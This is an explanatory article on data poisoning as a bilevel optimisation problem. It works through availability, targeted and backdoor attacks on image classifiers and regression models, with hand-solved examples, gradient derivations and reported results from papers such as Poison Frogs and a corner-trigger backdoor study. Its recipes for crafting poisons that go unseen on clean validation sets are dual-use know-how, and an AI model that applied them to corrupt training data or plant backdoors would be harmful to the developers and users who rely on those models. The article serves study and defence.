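# Data poisoning as an optimisation problem: the poisoned training set, the validation set and the limit on visible change

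## What is a data poisoning attack as an optimisation problem?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model behaves badly. The first attacks were on security software: a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and an email spam filter in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most later work concerns image classification, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers.

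In a data poisoning attack on images, an attacker changes a collection of pictures so slightly that they still look right to a person. When somebody else trains a classifier on them, it does poorly on ordinary pictures. The optimisation problem is to find the change that makes the trained classifier perform worst on ordinary pictures while keeping the changed pictures recognisable.

### Classifiers, loss and held-out images

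A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs, the list has ten labels. We write the classifier as f(x; θ), where x is the image and θ is the set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A neural network often has millions of parameters. The network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one.

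The loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. Image classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small over a training set of n images xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ:

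minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

In practice, a program starts from random parameters and computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the calculation and adjustment many thousands of times.

A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its training images, so developers keep some labelled images out of training. They use some of these, the validation set, during development to compare settings or decide when to stop training, and others, the test set, to measure accuracy at the end. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified held-out images it classifies correctly. Poisoning papers use these terms loosely. For instance, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) uses "validation accuracy" and "test accuracy" for the same numbers.

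### The two parties and the formula

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes the training images and a victim then trains a model on them. The attacker acts only once, and *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) stipulates that the attacker cannot modify the data after release. In the setting of Fowl and colleagues, the victim trains from scratch, and the attacker does not know the initial parameters, the training routine or the network's architecture.

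The attacker chooses a rule T that turns each clean training image xᵢ into a poisoned version T(xᵢ) and leaves its label unchanged. T must come from a feasible set C, which contains the rules that leave the images acceptable to a human viewer. A rule that turned every image black would ruin the model, but it is not in C because a viewer would notice the change.

The victim now trains in the usual way, except that the images are T(xᵢ). Call the resulting parameters θ*(T), with T in brackets because a different poison leads to a different model:

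θ*(T) minimises over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(T(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ )

This is the inner problem. The damage is the expected loss of that model on clean data, E[ ℓ( f(x; θ*(T)), y ) ], where E stands for the average over labelled images (x, y) from the same source as the original training set. There is no T around this x. The attacker has touched the training images only, and T affects the expected loss solely through the parameters. Put the pieces together and the whole problem reads:

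maximise over T in C: E[ ℓ( f(x; θ*(T)), y ) ]

where θ*(T) minimises over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(T(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ )

The upper line is the outer problem. The attacker chooses an allowed transform so that a model that fits the transformed training set as well as possible has the highest possible loss on clean images.

The formula has changed little for years. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a perturbation for each image in place of T, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) has almost the same two lines.

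Changes found by maximisation lower a model's accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. Fowl and colleagues changed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, reached 94.56% accuracy on clean test images after training on the original images and 90.52% after training on images with random noise of that size. With changes computed for the attack, its accuracy fell to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

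The attacker wants the model to make errors, but the formula uses loss. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes the outer aim as maximising the classification error. An error count changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow, so the attacker maximises loss instead. Two models with the same loss can have very different error rates. In a ten-class problem, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all labels has a mean loss of about 2.3. So does a model that gets 95 images in 100 right with near-certainty and gives the true label of the other five a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Cross-entropy also has no upper bound, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) mentions exploding gradients as a result. To avoid them, the attacker in that paper minimises the cross-entropy with respect to the wrong labels instead of maximising it for the right one.

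### Why there are two levels

The attacker cannot set the model's parameters θ directly. The attacker chooses T before the model exists, and the victim later picks θ to serve its own goals. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* calls the two parties in this kind of problem the leader and the follower. The leader has to work out how the follower will respond to each possible move, and choose with that response in mind. The inner problem, in which the victim picks θ, is therefore a constraint on the outer problem, in which the attacker chooses T.

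A second difficulty, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that the two levels have opposing goals on data from the same distribution. The victim lowers the loss on training images, while the attacker raises it on clean ones. If T leaves every image unchanged, the attacker fails when the victim succeeds, since a model that fits ordinary photographs tends to do well on other ordinary photographs. With a successful T, the training loss still falls, but the clean loss ends up high.

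Solving this problem directly is infeasible for a deep network. The attacker must train a model just to score one candidate T. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, so an attacker who adjusts every pixel value has about 154 million numbers to choose. Fowl and colleagues explain that the attacker would have to trace the effect of each number through the victim's entire training run to improve them by a single gradient step.

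### The contrast with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that an already trained model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues separate the two attacks by stage: adversarial examples belong to deployment, when the model is finished, and poisoning belongs to training. In the notation above, the maker of an adversarial example solves

maximise over δ: ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y )

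with a limit on the size of δ, the change to the pixels. Here θ is a constant. There is one level, one test image, and no training to anticipate, which makes the problem easy by comparison.

However, the same altered picture can serve as both an adversarial example and a poison. The poison behind the 6.25% figure consisted of adversarial examples. Fowl and colleagues computed them against a fixed model that they had trained on clean images, kept the original labels, and supplied them as training data. Whether a picture acts as an adversarial example or a poison therefore depends on whether somebody shows it to a finished model or trains a model on it.

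Adversarial training, a common defence, adds to the confusion because it also trains the model on adversarial examples. But the victim makes these examples, and keeps making new ones as the model changes during training, so that the model becomes insensitive to small alterations. A poisoned training set is fixed, so the model only has to fit those exact pictures.

### Adding and filtering

Most papers take T to be addition, T(xᵢ) = xᵢ + δᵢ, with a separate perturbation δᵢ of limited size for each image. Cinà and colleagues also write their general formula this way, but say in a footnote that a manipulation function could replace the sum.

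Sadasivan and colleagues use another kind of transform, filtering. They replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, an operation known as convolution. The table of weights is the filter, and each class gets its own, so all the cats get one faint blur and all the ships another. In each filter, one randomly placed weight equals 1 and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur parameter (0.3 for CIFAR-10). A final rescaling keeps the pixel values in range. A network can then learn to recognise the blur instead of the animal or the ship, which doesn't help it classify clean photographs. Training on the filtered images reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.66% to 18.48%.

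In this example, the choice of filter depends on the class, so T(xᵢ) has to be shorthand for a rule that may use the label yᵢ as well as the pixels. The filters come from a random number generator with a secret seed rather than from solving the maximisation problem. The resulting member of C does a lot of damage, but it isn't guaranteed to be the most damaging one.

Any transform can be written as an additive change, because the filtered image equals xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the filtered image minus the clean one. Additive and filtering methods therefore differ in C. A limit on pixel changes rules out large differences anywhere, whereas a mild blur produces large differences along the edges of objects but leaves the picture readable. The original filtering method has no fixed pixel limit, so for a fair comparison with additive methods, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that changes each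 pixel value by at most 8/255.

### What the definition leaves open

To describe a particular attack with the formula, we must specify what C contains, which images the outer average covers, and how the victim trains.

C covers the size and kind of change and how many images the attacker can alter. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data, so under their definition T leaves the remaining images unchanged. If the attacker adds new images, the victim's sum needs extra terms. Cinà and colleagues allow for this by writing the training set as clean samples plus poisoned ones, and they also let the attacker choose the labels of the poisoned samples.

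The sources use similar formulas but take the outer average over different images. Fowl and colleagues take the expectation over the whole distribution of clean images, which nobody can compute. Cinà and colleagues use a finite validation set and recommend judging the attack on separate test images, because an attacker usually cannot know in advance exactly which images the model will be given. Liu and colleagues use the clean test set in the objective itself. The choice of images also determines the type of attack. The same scheme gives a targeted attack when the average is over a few selected images, and a backdoor attack when it is over images carrying a trigger pattern. A victim who holds back part of the poisoned collection for validation is not measuring the outer objective, because those images are not clean.

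The formula idealises the victim's training more than any other part of the problem. A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training set about equally well, although "minimises over θ" suggests a single answer, and these settings may perform differently on clean images. The victim also chooses the architecture, may start from a pretrained model, and can alter the images before training. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) points out that the standard methods assume the victim trains on the released images unchanged.

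The whole result can depend on that assumption. Liu and colleagues tested an older method, error-minimising noise, which reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24.82% under ordinary training. When the victim's training included converting images to greyscale, accuracy was 89.15%, level with the 88.84% for unpoisoned images under the same treatment.

### Saboteurs, owners and the names in use

The formula does not depend on the attacker's identity or motive. It applies to a saboteur who wants to spoil a company's model or a photographer who does not want their scraped pictures used for training. Fowl and colleagues had in mind a social media company that must show its users' images publicly but does not want competitors to train on them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey the protective uses and describe them as the same mathematics with the roles reversed.

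The attacker's motive affects which versions of the problem are believable. Cinà and colleagues object that attacks on deep networks need control over a high fraction of the training set, which a saboteur could rarely get when the data come from the open web or from many contributors. This objection is sound for saboteurs but much weaker for a company that alters every picture on its own platform before anyone can download it, although a scraper may still hold clean copies from earlier. Owners, however, commit to one T at release, and the victim can then study the images for as long as it takes to find a countermeasure. Zhang and colleagues therefore give little weight to evidence that a protection works against someone who does not know about it.

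The two motives led to two vocabularies. Security researchers use "availability attacks" or "indiscriminate poisoning", while *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "untargeted". Papers on protection tend to use "unlearnable examples". Liu and colleagues list generalisation attacks, delusive attacks and perturbative availability poisons as further names for the same family. "Unlearnable examples" is ambiguous because some authors use it for any poison with this aim and others for the error-minimising recipe specifically. For example, the formula that *Unlearnable Faces* gives as the standard objective minimises the training loss at both levels and does not include clean images.

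Papers can use "attacker" and "defender" in opposite ways. Sadasivan and colleagues call the party that poisons the images the attacker and the party that trains on them the defender. Liu and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

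## What does the problem look like in a case small enough to solve by hand?

The smallest useful case has one parameter and two training points. The model, y = wx, multiplies its input x by the parameter w, and the training points are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The model predicts a number instead of a label, which makes this regression. The problem still has the same two levels as the one for images, and both can be solved exactly.

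### Two points and one parameter

The victim chooses w to minimise the squared error, Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so Σxᵢ(wxᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, and therefore

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ²

On the clean points this gives w = (1 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1, a line that passes through both of them.

Now let the attacker move each x by at most 0.2 and leave the y values, like the labels of images, unchanged. The feasible set is a square, with x₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 1.8 and 2.2. For any choice in that square, the victim ends up with

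w = (x₁ + 2x₂) / (x₁² + x₂²)

The attacker measures the damage on one clean validation point, (1.5, 1.5), where the squared error is (1.5w − 1.5)² = 2.25(w − 1)². The error grows with the distance between w and 1, so the attacker needs to compare only the largest and smallest w in the square.

The derivative of w with respect to either input is

∂w/∂xⱼ = (yⱼ − 2wxⱼ) / Σxᵢ²

The derivative of w with respect to xⱼ is negative when 2wxⱼ is larger than yⱼ, that is, when the model predicts more than half of the correct value. This holds everywhere in the square. The numerator of w is at least 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4 and the denominator is at most 1.44 + 4.84 = 6.28, so w is at least 0.70. Then 2wx₁ is at least 1.12, which is more than y₁ = 1, and 2wx₂ is at least 2.52, which is more than y₂ = 2. So w falls as either input grows, and it is largest at the corner where both inputs are smallest and smallest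 at the opposite corner.

| Training inputs (x₁, x₂) | Trained w | Squared error at (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 2.0), clean | 1.000 | 0 |
| (0.8, 1.8) | 1.134 | 0.040 |
| (1.2, 2.2) | 0.892 | 0.026 |
| (0.8, 2.2) | 0.949 | 0.006 |
| (1.2, 1.8) | 1.026 | 0.001 |

The worst poison is (0.8, 1.8). Moving the two inputs in opposite directions does little harm, because one change raises w and the other lowers it. The victim would see little wrong during training, because the poisoned line misses its two training points by only 0.09 and 0.04. This gives a mean squared error of about 0.005, an eighth of the error on the clean point.

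Suppose the validation input also moves by −0.2, from 1.5 to 1.3. The model predicts 1.3 × 1.134 = 1.474, and the squared error is only about 0.0007, some sixty times smaller than before. The error is small because the poisoned training points (0.8, 1) and (1.8, 2) and the shifted validation point (1.3, 1.5) all lie on the line y = x + 0.2, which the model fits as closely as a line through the origin can. The damage seen on clean inputs therefore almost disappears under a matched transform, meaning the same operation on training and validation data. Damage from filters and other transforms of whole image sets may also disappear when the validation images are transformed in the same way.

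An attacker who had no formula for w would search by gradient ascent, which works like ordinary training except that each small step increases the damage. This search never moves if it starts from the clean data, because the validation error there is zero, its lowest possible value, and so its slope is zero too. If the attacker first nudges both inputs down a little, the search reaches (0.8, 1.8). If the attacker nudges them up instead, it gets stuck at (1.2, 2.2), a second-best answer where the error is 0.026 and every small step back reduces it.

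### The gradient when there is no formula

For most models, no formula gives the trained parameters in terms of the data. The attacker can still work out how the parameters respond to a small change in the data, as long as the training loss is smooth. X denotes all the numbers the attacker can change, L(θ, X) the training loss and V(θ) the loss on clean validation data. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, the list of a function's slopes in each of its variables.

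When training has converged, the training loss is flat in every parameter:

∇θ L(θ*(X), X) = 0

This is true for the current X and for every X close to it. If the attacker changes X slightly, the trained parameters must move in just the way that keeps the left side at zero. Differentiating with respect to X gives

H · (dθ*/dX) + M = 0

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, known as the Hessian. M contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the slope in each parameter changes when the attacker changes each number in X. Rearranging, and then applying the chain rule to the validation loss, we get

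dθ*/dX = −H⁻¹M

∇ₓV = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θV

where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. The implicit function theorem supplies the missing guarantee: if H has an inverse, there is exactly one smooth response θ*(X) near the current solution, so the derivative in these lines exists.

Changing the data gives the training loss a slope at the old parameters. M gives that slope, and retraining moves the parameters until it is zero again. H converts a move of the parameters into a change in slope. The attacker knows the slope and needs the move that cancels it, so the calculation uses the inverse of H. With one parameter, this means dividing by the curvature. With many parameters, moving one also changes the slopes in the others, so the attacker has to solve for all the moves together by multiplying by H⁻¹. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse, since the victim could end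 up anywhere along that direction.

The two-point example provides a quick check. With half the squared error as the loss, H is Σxᵢ² and the entries of M are 2wxⱼ − yⱼ, so −M/H is the derivative from before. At the clean points, it equals −0.2 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂. This predicts that moving both inputs by −0.2 will raise w by about 0.12, to 1.12. The true value is 1.134. The estimate differs because it treats w as a linear function of the inputs, when the actual relationship is curved.

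*Hard to Forget* (2021), a paper on poisoning models that must later delete some of their data, uses the same derivation to avoid tracing gradients through every training step, but the attacker must then assume that training converged. H is also large. A linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten labels has 7,840 weights, so H has about 61 million entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

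The attacker can avoid computing the inverse of H. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) writes the gradient using the solution v of a linear system, which in the notation above is Hv = ∇θV. The gradient is then −Mᵀv, so one system is enough however many pixels the attacker controls. An iterative solver can approximate v using products of H with vectors, without forming the full matrix.

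Poisoning does much more damage when the attacker approximates the solution to the inner problem well. Grazzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 45,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change 9,000 of them, each by a Euclidean distance of up to 5. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.18 per pixel when spread evenly, so a viewer would probably notice.) They compared six methods, giving each the same computing budget and 200 random settings. The three strongest attacks ran between 155 and 418 inner training steps per update of the poison and reduced test accuracy to between 76.8% and 78.1%. Two methods that ran a single inner step on a small batch of images left it near 91%. A model that seems to resist poisoning may therefore have been tested only against attacks that solved the inner problem badly.

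### One bad digit in a hundred

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced gradient attacks of this kind. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on both sides. Its loss, the hinge loss, is zero for a training point beyond the margin on the correct side. For any other point, it grows linearly with distance from that margin. The loss has a kink where these two parts meet, so the plain derivation above does not apply.

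Biggio and colleagues used the SVM's optimality conditions, which sort the training points into three groups. Points beyond the margin on the correct side have no influence on the boundary. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side have the maximum influence the settings allow, and training sets the influence of points exactly on the margin between these two extremes. As long as no point changes group, the solution varies smoothly with the data, and the conditions for the points on the margin form a system of linear equations. As before, differentiating the system gives a matrix to invert, now with one row for each point on the margin and one for the boundary's offset.

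The attack adds a single point to the training set, starting with a copy of a point from one class labelled as the other. The attacker then moves it in small fixed steps in the direction that raises the hinge loss on a validation set, updating the SVM after each step. The steps must be small because a large one could push some point into a different group, where the computed gradient no longer applies. If the attack point drifts into the group without influence, the attack stops making progress. On artificial two-dimensional data, the attack on a linear SVM ended in a corner of the permitted box, as in the worked example, because the validation loss kept rising with distance.

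Biggio and colleagues' digit experiment used pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they show, one attack image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the wrong label alone caused. The optimised images look like blurred mixtures of the two digits. The foot of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, and the lower part of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8.

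These were favourable examples on a tiny training set, and results varied a lot over repeated runs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a follow-up with the same digit pairs and number of training images, reports that the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. The attacker also chose the label of the added image and knew the victim's whole training set. Biggio and colleagues call the control over labels an important practical limitation, since a person who checked the labels could reject a 7 marked as a 1.

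### Optimality conditions in place of training

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned this approach into a general recipe. They remove the phrase "θ minimises the training loss" from the problem and put the conditions for a minimum in its place. For a learner without constraints of its own, the result is a problem with one level:

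choose X and θ together to optimise the attacker's objective, subject to ∇θ L(θ, X) = 0

In the two-point example, the attacker would maximise 2.25(w − 1)² over x₁, x₂ and w, subject to w(x₁² + x₂²) = x₁ + 2x₂. This constraint requires the training loss to be flat at w, and it replaces the requirement that w minimise the loss. The two requirements are equivalent if the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a convex loss is flat only at a minimum. A neural network's loss can also be flat at points where no sensible training run would stop.

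The attacker still has to retrain the model. Mei and Zhu's algorithm takes a gradient step on the data, moves the result back into the feasible set if necessary, trains the model again and repeats. The gradient comes from the implicit function theorem, and computing it requires inverting a matrix. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, this matrix is the Hessian. A penalty on large weights in the victim's training loss guarantees that the inverse exists.

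Unlike the attacker in the previous section, this attacker wants the victim to learn a particular model. Every change it makes to the data adds to a penalty. In one experiment with 4,601 emails, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The optimised changes achieved this with a penalty of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's count from every email.

Another of their examples can also be solved by hand. The data are the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000, and an ordinary straight-line fit has a slope of −0.1 days per year, a warming trend. The attacker can alter the day counts and wants the slope to be zero. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the counts, in which each year's weight is proportional to its distance from 1950. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the changes are spread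 in proportion to those weights, with about 5 days at either end of the century and almost nothing in the middle. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the whole change goes on one year at the end, where each day affects the slope most. Flattening the line then takes a change of about 170 days in a single winter, which anybody who looked at the plot would notice. So how the attacker measures change can determine what the attack looks like, even when the effect on the slope is the same.

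### A regression attack from 2026

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, poison a regression model whose training is harder to differentiate. Its loss includes a penalty on the absolute value of each parameter. This penalty sets many parameters to exactly zero, and it has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Solla and Royset smooth the inner problem, compute gradients at several nearby points and combine them into a step. As in the Lake Mendota example, the attacker changes only the responses (the y values), but here the aim is to maximise the error on a clean validation set.

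With 100 synthetic training examples and 50 input features, the attack raised the average validation error over five datasets from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the algorithm. Solla and Royset describe this as more than double, although only the highest figure is more than twice 8.48. They also describe the permitted change as 3% of the magnitude of the response vector. Their formula limits the squared length of the change to 3% of the squared length of the response vector, which allows a change of up to about 17% of the vector's length and makes the attack less subtle than they describe.

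The best of 2,000 random changes within the same limit raised the validation error to only 11.3, an increase about a third as large as the one the optimised changes produced. The optimised poison caused lower errors on separate test data (12.7 to 13.4) than on the validation set, because the attacker had fitted it to those validation examples.

### Do linear classifiers need the two levels at all?

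Random search is a weak baseline, and a well-chosen rule of thumb might do better. In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Vascon and colleagues ask whether an attacker needs to solve the two-level problem (the hammer) to poison a target as easy as a linear classifier (the nut). Their method, BetaPoisoning, does not use the victim's model. It puts a poisoned image where images of one class are densest and gives it the label of another class, so that no straight boundary can separate the two classes. To reduce computation further, it builds each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of existing ones. For MNIST, the attacker then has about 15 weights to adjust instead of 784 pixels.

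The method is much faster because it trains no model while making the poison. It took about 11 seconds to make 100 poisoned digits for an SVM, while the 2012 attack took 123 to 168 seconds. For logistic regression on frogs and ships from CIFAR-10, it took about 9 seconds, while the gradient attack took 16,851 seconds, or more than four and a half hours. In both cases the poison made up 20% of the training set. The method reduced accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks did, and sometimes more when the victim's classifier only weakly penalised large weights.

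BetaPoisoning doesn't find the solution of the two-level problem, though. In a two-dimensional illustration, the most damaging position for a poisoned point lies far from the data, while the heuristic puts it in the middle of a class. The experiments support the claim that it can match an existing gradient method, which is easier than matching the best possible attack. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) suggests how much stronger than gradient methods an attack can be. Its attack, which steers the victim towards a chosen bad model, reduced test accuracy by at least 8.6% more than the gradient attacks when the poison amounted to 30% of the training set. The comparison somewhat handicapped the gradient attacks, which were so slow on the full set of 13,007 images that the experimenters had to reuse copies of each poisoned point.

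The heuristic also depends on wrong labels. If the attacker has to keep every label and may change each pixel only slightly, as in most of the image attacks in this field, they can't move a poisoned frog image to the middle of the ship images, so BetaPoisoning doesn't help. Using the exact gradient isn't practical for deep networks either. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, rule out the implicit method for these networks because it is too complex to compute, so attackers have to rely on approximations.

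## How do different attacks fill in the same formula?

Most attacks on image classifiers use the same form of the two-level problem, though they solve it in many ways. Each attack specifies four parts: the outer loss, the data on which the attacker measures it, the feasible set, and the poisoned fraction.

optimise over P in C: the outer loss of the model with parameters θ*(P), measured on the outer data

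where θ*(P) minimises over θ: the average of ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) over all (x, y) in P

P is the complete poisoned training set. It replaces the transform T because some attackers add images or change labels as well as altering pixels. C now contains every training set the attacker may produce. The poisoned fraction is one of the limits that define C, but papers usually report it separately because it depends on how much of the data the attacker can reach, while the other limits mostly depend on what a person would notice.

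### Availability, targeted and backdoor objectives

All three types of attack have the same inner problem, so only the outer problem needs writing out. V is a set of clean validation images, z is the one image a targeted attacker cares about, y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and x ⊕ s is the image x with the trigger s on it. The formulas follow the survey by Cinà and colleagues.

| Attack | Outer problem |
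|---|---|
| Availability | maximise the average over V of ℓ( f(x; θ*), y ) |
| Targeted | minimise ℓ( f(z; θ*), y′ ) + the average over V of ℓ( f(x; θ*), y ) |
| Backdoor | minimise the average over V of ℓ( f(x ⊕ s; θ*), y′ ) + the average over V of ℓ( f(x; θ*), y ) |

An availability attacker maximises the average loss on clean images, but targeted and backdoor attackers minimise it because they want the model to work normally for everybody else. They also minimise the loss towards the wrong label y′. The outer loss can differ from the victim's training loss. For example, *MetaPoison* (2020), a targeted attack, uses an outer loss from work on adversarial examples.

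Many papers leave out the clean-image term. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) writes the targeted problem with the loss on z alone. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does the same and states the requirement to preserve accuracy only in words. This usually works because the inner problem fits the model to the whole training set. If 99% of the training images are untouched, a model that fits them will classify most clean images correctly even without the extra term. The missing term would matter if a large fraction of the images were poisoned.

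### Poison Frogs and the validation score

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a targeted attack can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker slightly alters an ordinary photograph of a dog and adds it to the training set, still labelled "dog".

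The alteration works on the image's features, the numbers that a network's second-last layer passes to the last layer. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x, z for the fish and b for the original dog, the poison is the image that solves

minimise over x: ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

This makes the poison's features resemble those of the fish while its pixels stay close to the dog's. The number β sets the balance between these two goals.

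The attack suits transfer learning, in which the victim takes a pretrained network and trains only the last layer. φ then stays fixed, and the attacker may well know it, because many developers start from the same public networks. Training has to rotate the boundary between dogs and fish, by 23 degrees on average in the experiments, to label the poison "dog". The target fish has almost the same features as the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too.

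Shafahi and colleagues trained a model on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. They repeated the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2%, and by 0.4% in the worst case. The attack always succeeded partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit the poison whatever its label.

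A victim who checks such a model on clean images learns almost nothing, because one error in 1,099 images changes the accuracy by 0.09 percentage points and the validation set probably doesn't contain the target. Defences that look for training images which lower overall performance fail for the same reason. An availability attack, by contrast, shows up at once on clean validation images. Cinà and colleagues consider it unworkable against a customer who pays someone else to train a model and then checks its accuracy.

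The attack is much harder when the victim trains every layer. A single poison failed in this setting because the early layers adjusted until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisons from 50 different CIFAR-10 images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. This made the model classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The attack worked better on targets that were already hard for the clean model to classify, succeeding on 70% of unusual aeroplanes compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

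One reservation about these results is that the victim's network started from pretrained weights. Another is that blending at 30% opacity can change a pixel value by up to 76 steps out of 255, far more than the usual limit of 8, although Shafahi and colleagues report that the blend is not noticeable for some targets.

### From one photograph to one object

A car appears at a new angle and in new light each time it passes a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore replace z in the outer problem with an average over all views of an object, and test the poison on views the attacker didn't have.

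This change to one slot in the formula exposes a weakness in Witches' Brew, then the best targeted method. When Chen and colleagues tested it on a car photographed from many directions, the poison worked mainly when the test views included the angle the attacker had used. Their own method improved the success rate by 19.49%, averaged over four models. In a separate test with varying backgrounds and lighting, its success rate was 54.92%, while models trained without poison never made the mistake the attacker wanted.

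### Backdoors and the second validation set

A backdoor needs two validation sets: clean images, on which the model should do well, and images with the trigger, to which it should give the attacker's label. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured success on both and compared the results with random label flipping.

The experiments used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the second of which contains small pictures of clothing. The attacked models were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The backdoor attack stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and changed their labels to class 0. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images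 from other classes that the model assigns to class 0. Images that truly belong to class 0 are left out because they would count as successes even without a backdoor.

The results on MNIST for two of the models were as follows.

| Model | Poisoned fraction | Clean accuracy, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0% | 90.05% | 90.05% | – |
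| | 5% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| | 10% | 85.90% | 89.80% | 98.89% |
| | 20% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Random forest | 0% | 94.75% | 94.75% | – |
| | 5% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |
| | 10% | 94.40% | 94.45% | 100% |
| | 20% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

Across both datasets and all three models, the attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100%. The largest loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor was 3.3 percentage points. A victim with only the clean set would have seen nothing unusual in most of these models. To build the set of triggered inputs, the victim would need to know or guess the trigger.

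The attacker's task was easy. The corner of an MNIST image is almost always black, so even a linear model can learn a large weight for those nine pixels without changing its predictions on clean digits. Because the success rate was already near its ceiling with a poisoned fraction of 5%, we can't tell from this experiment how small the fraction could be. Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed, so differences of less than about a percentage point may be due to chance.

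### Changing, adding and relabelling

An attacker can change existing images, add new ones, or leave the pixels alone and flip labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) covers most of these options with three numbers. The attacker may modify at most n training examples, changing each pixel by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ν to zero gives a clean-label attack, and setting ε to zero gives label flipping. In a more permissive version, the attacker can replace up to n examples with entirely different ones.

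The meaning of the poisoned fraction depends on whether the attacker alters existing images, which keeps the training set the same size, or adds new ones. In a dataset of 10,000 images, an attacker who alters 5,000 controls half of the training set and leaves 5,000 clean images. An attacker who adds 10,000 new images also controls half, but the victim still has all 10,000 clean ones. Two papers that both report a fraction of 50% may therefore describe quite different situations.

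The fraction of the data an attacker can realistically poison depends on where the data comes from. *SAGE* (2026) cites research showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images from the web, by buying expired internet domains. That is about 40,000 images, but it is a tenth of the share that 50 poisoned images make up in CIFAR-10, which is 0.1%.

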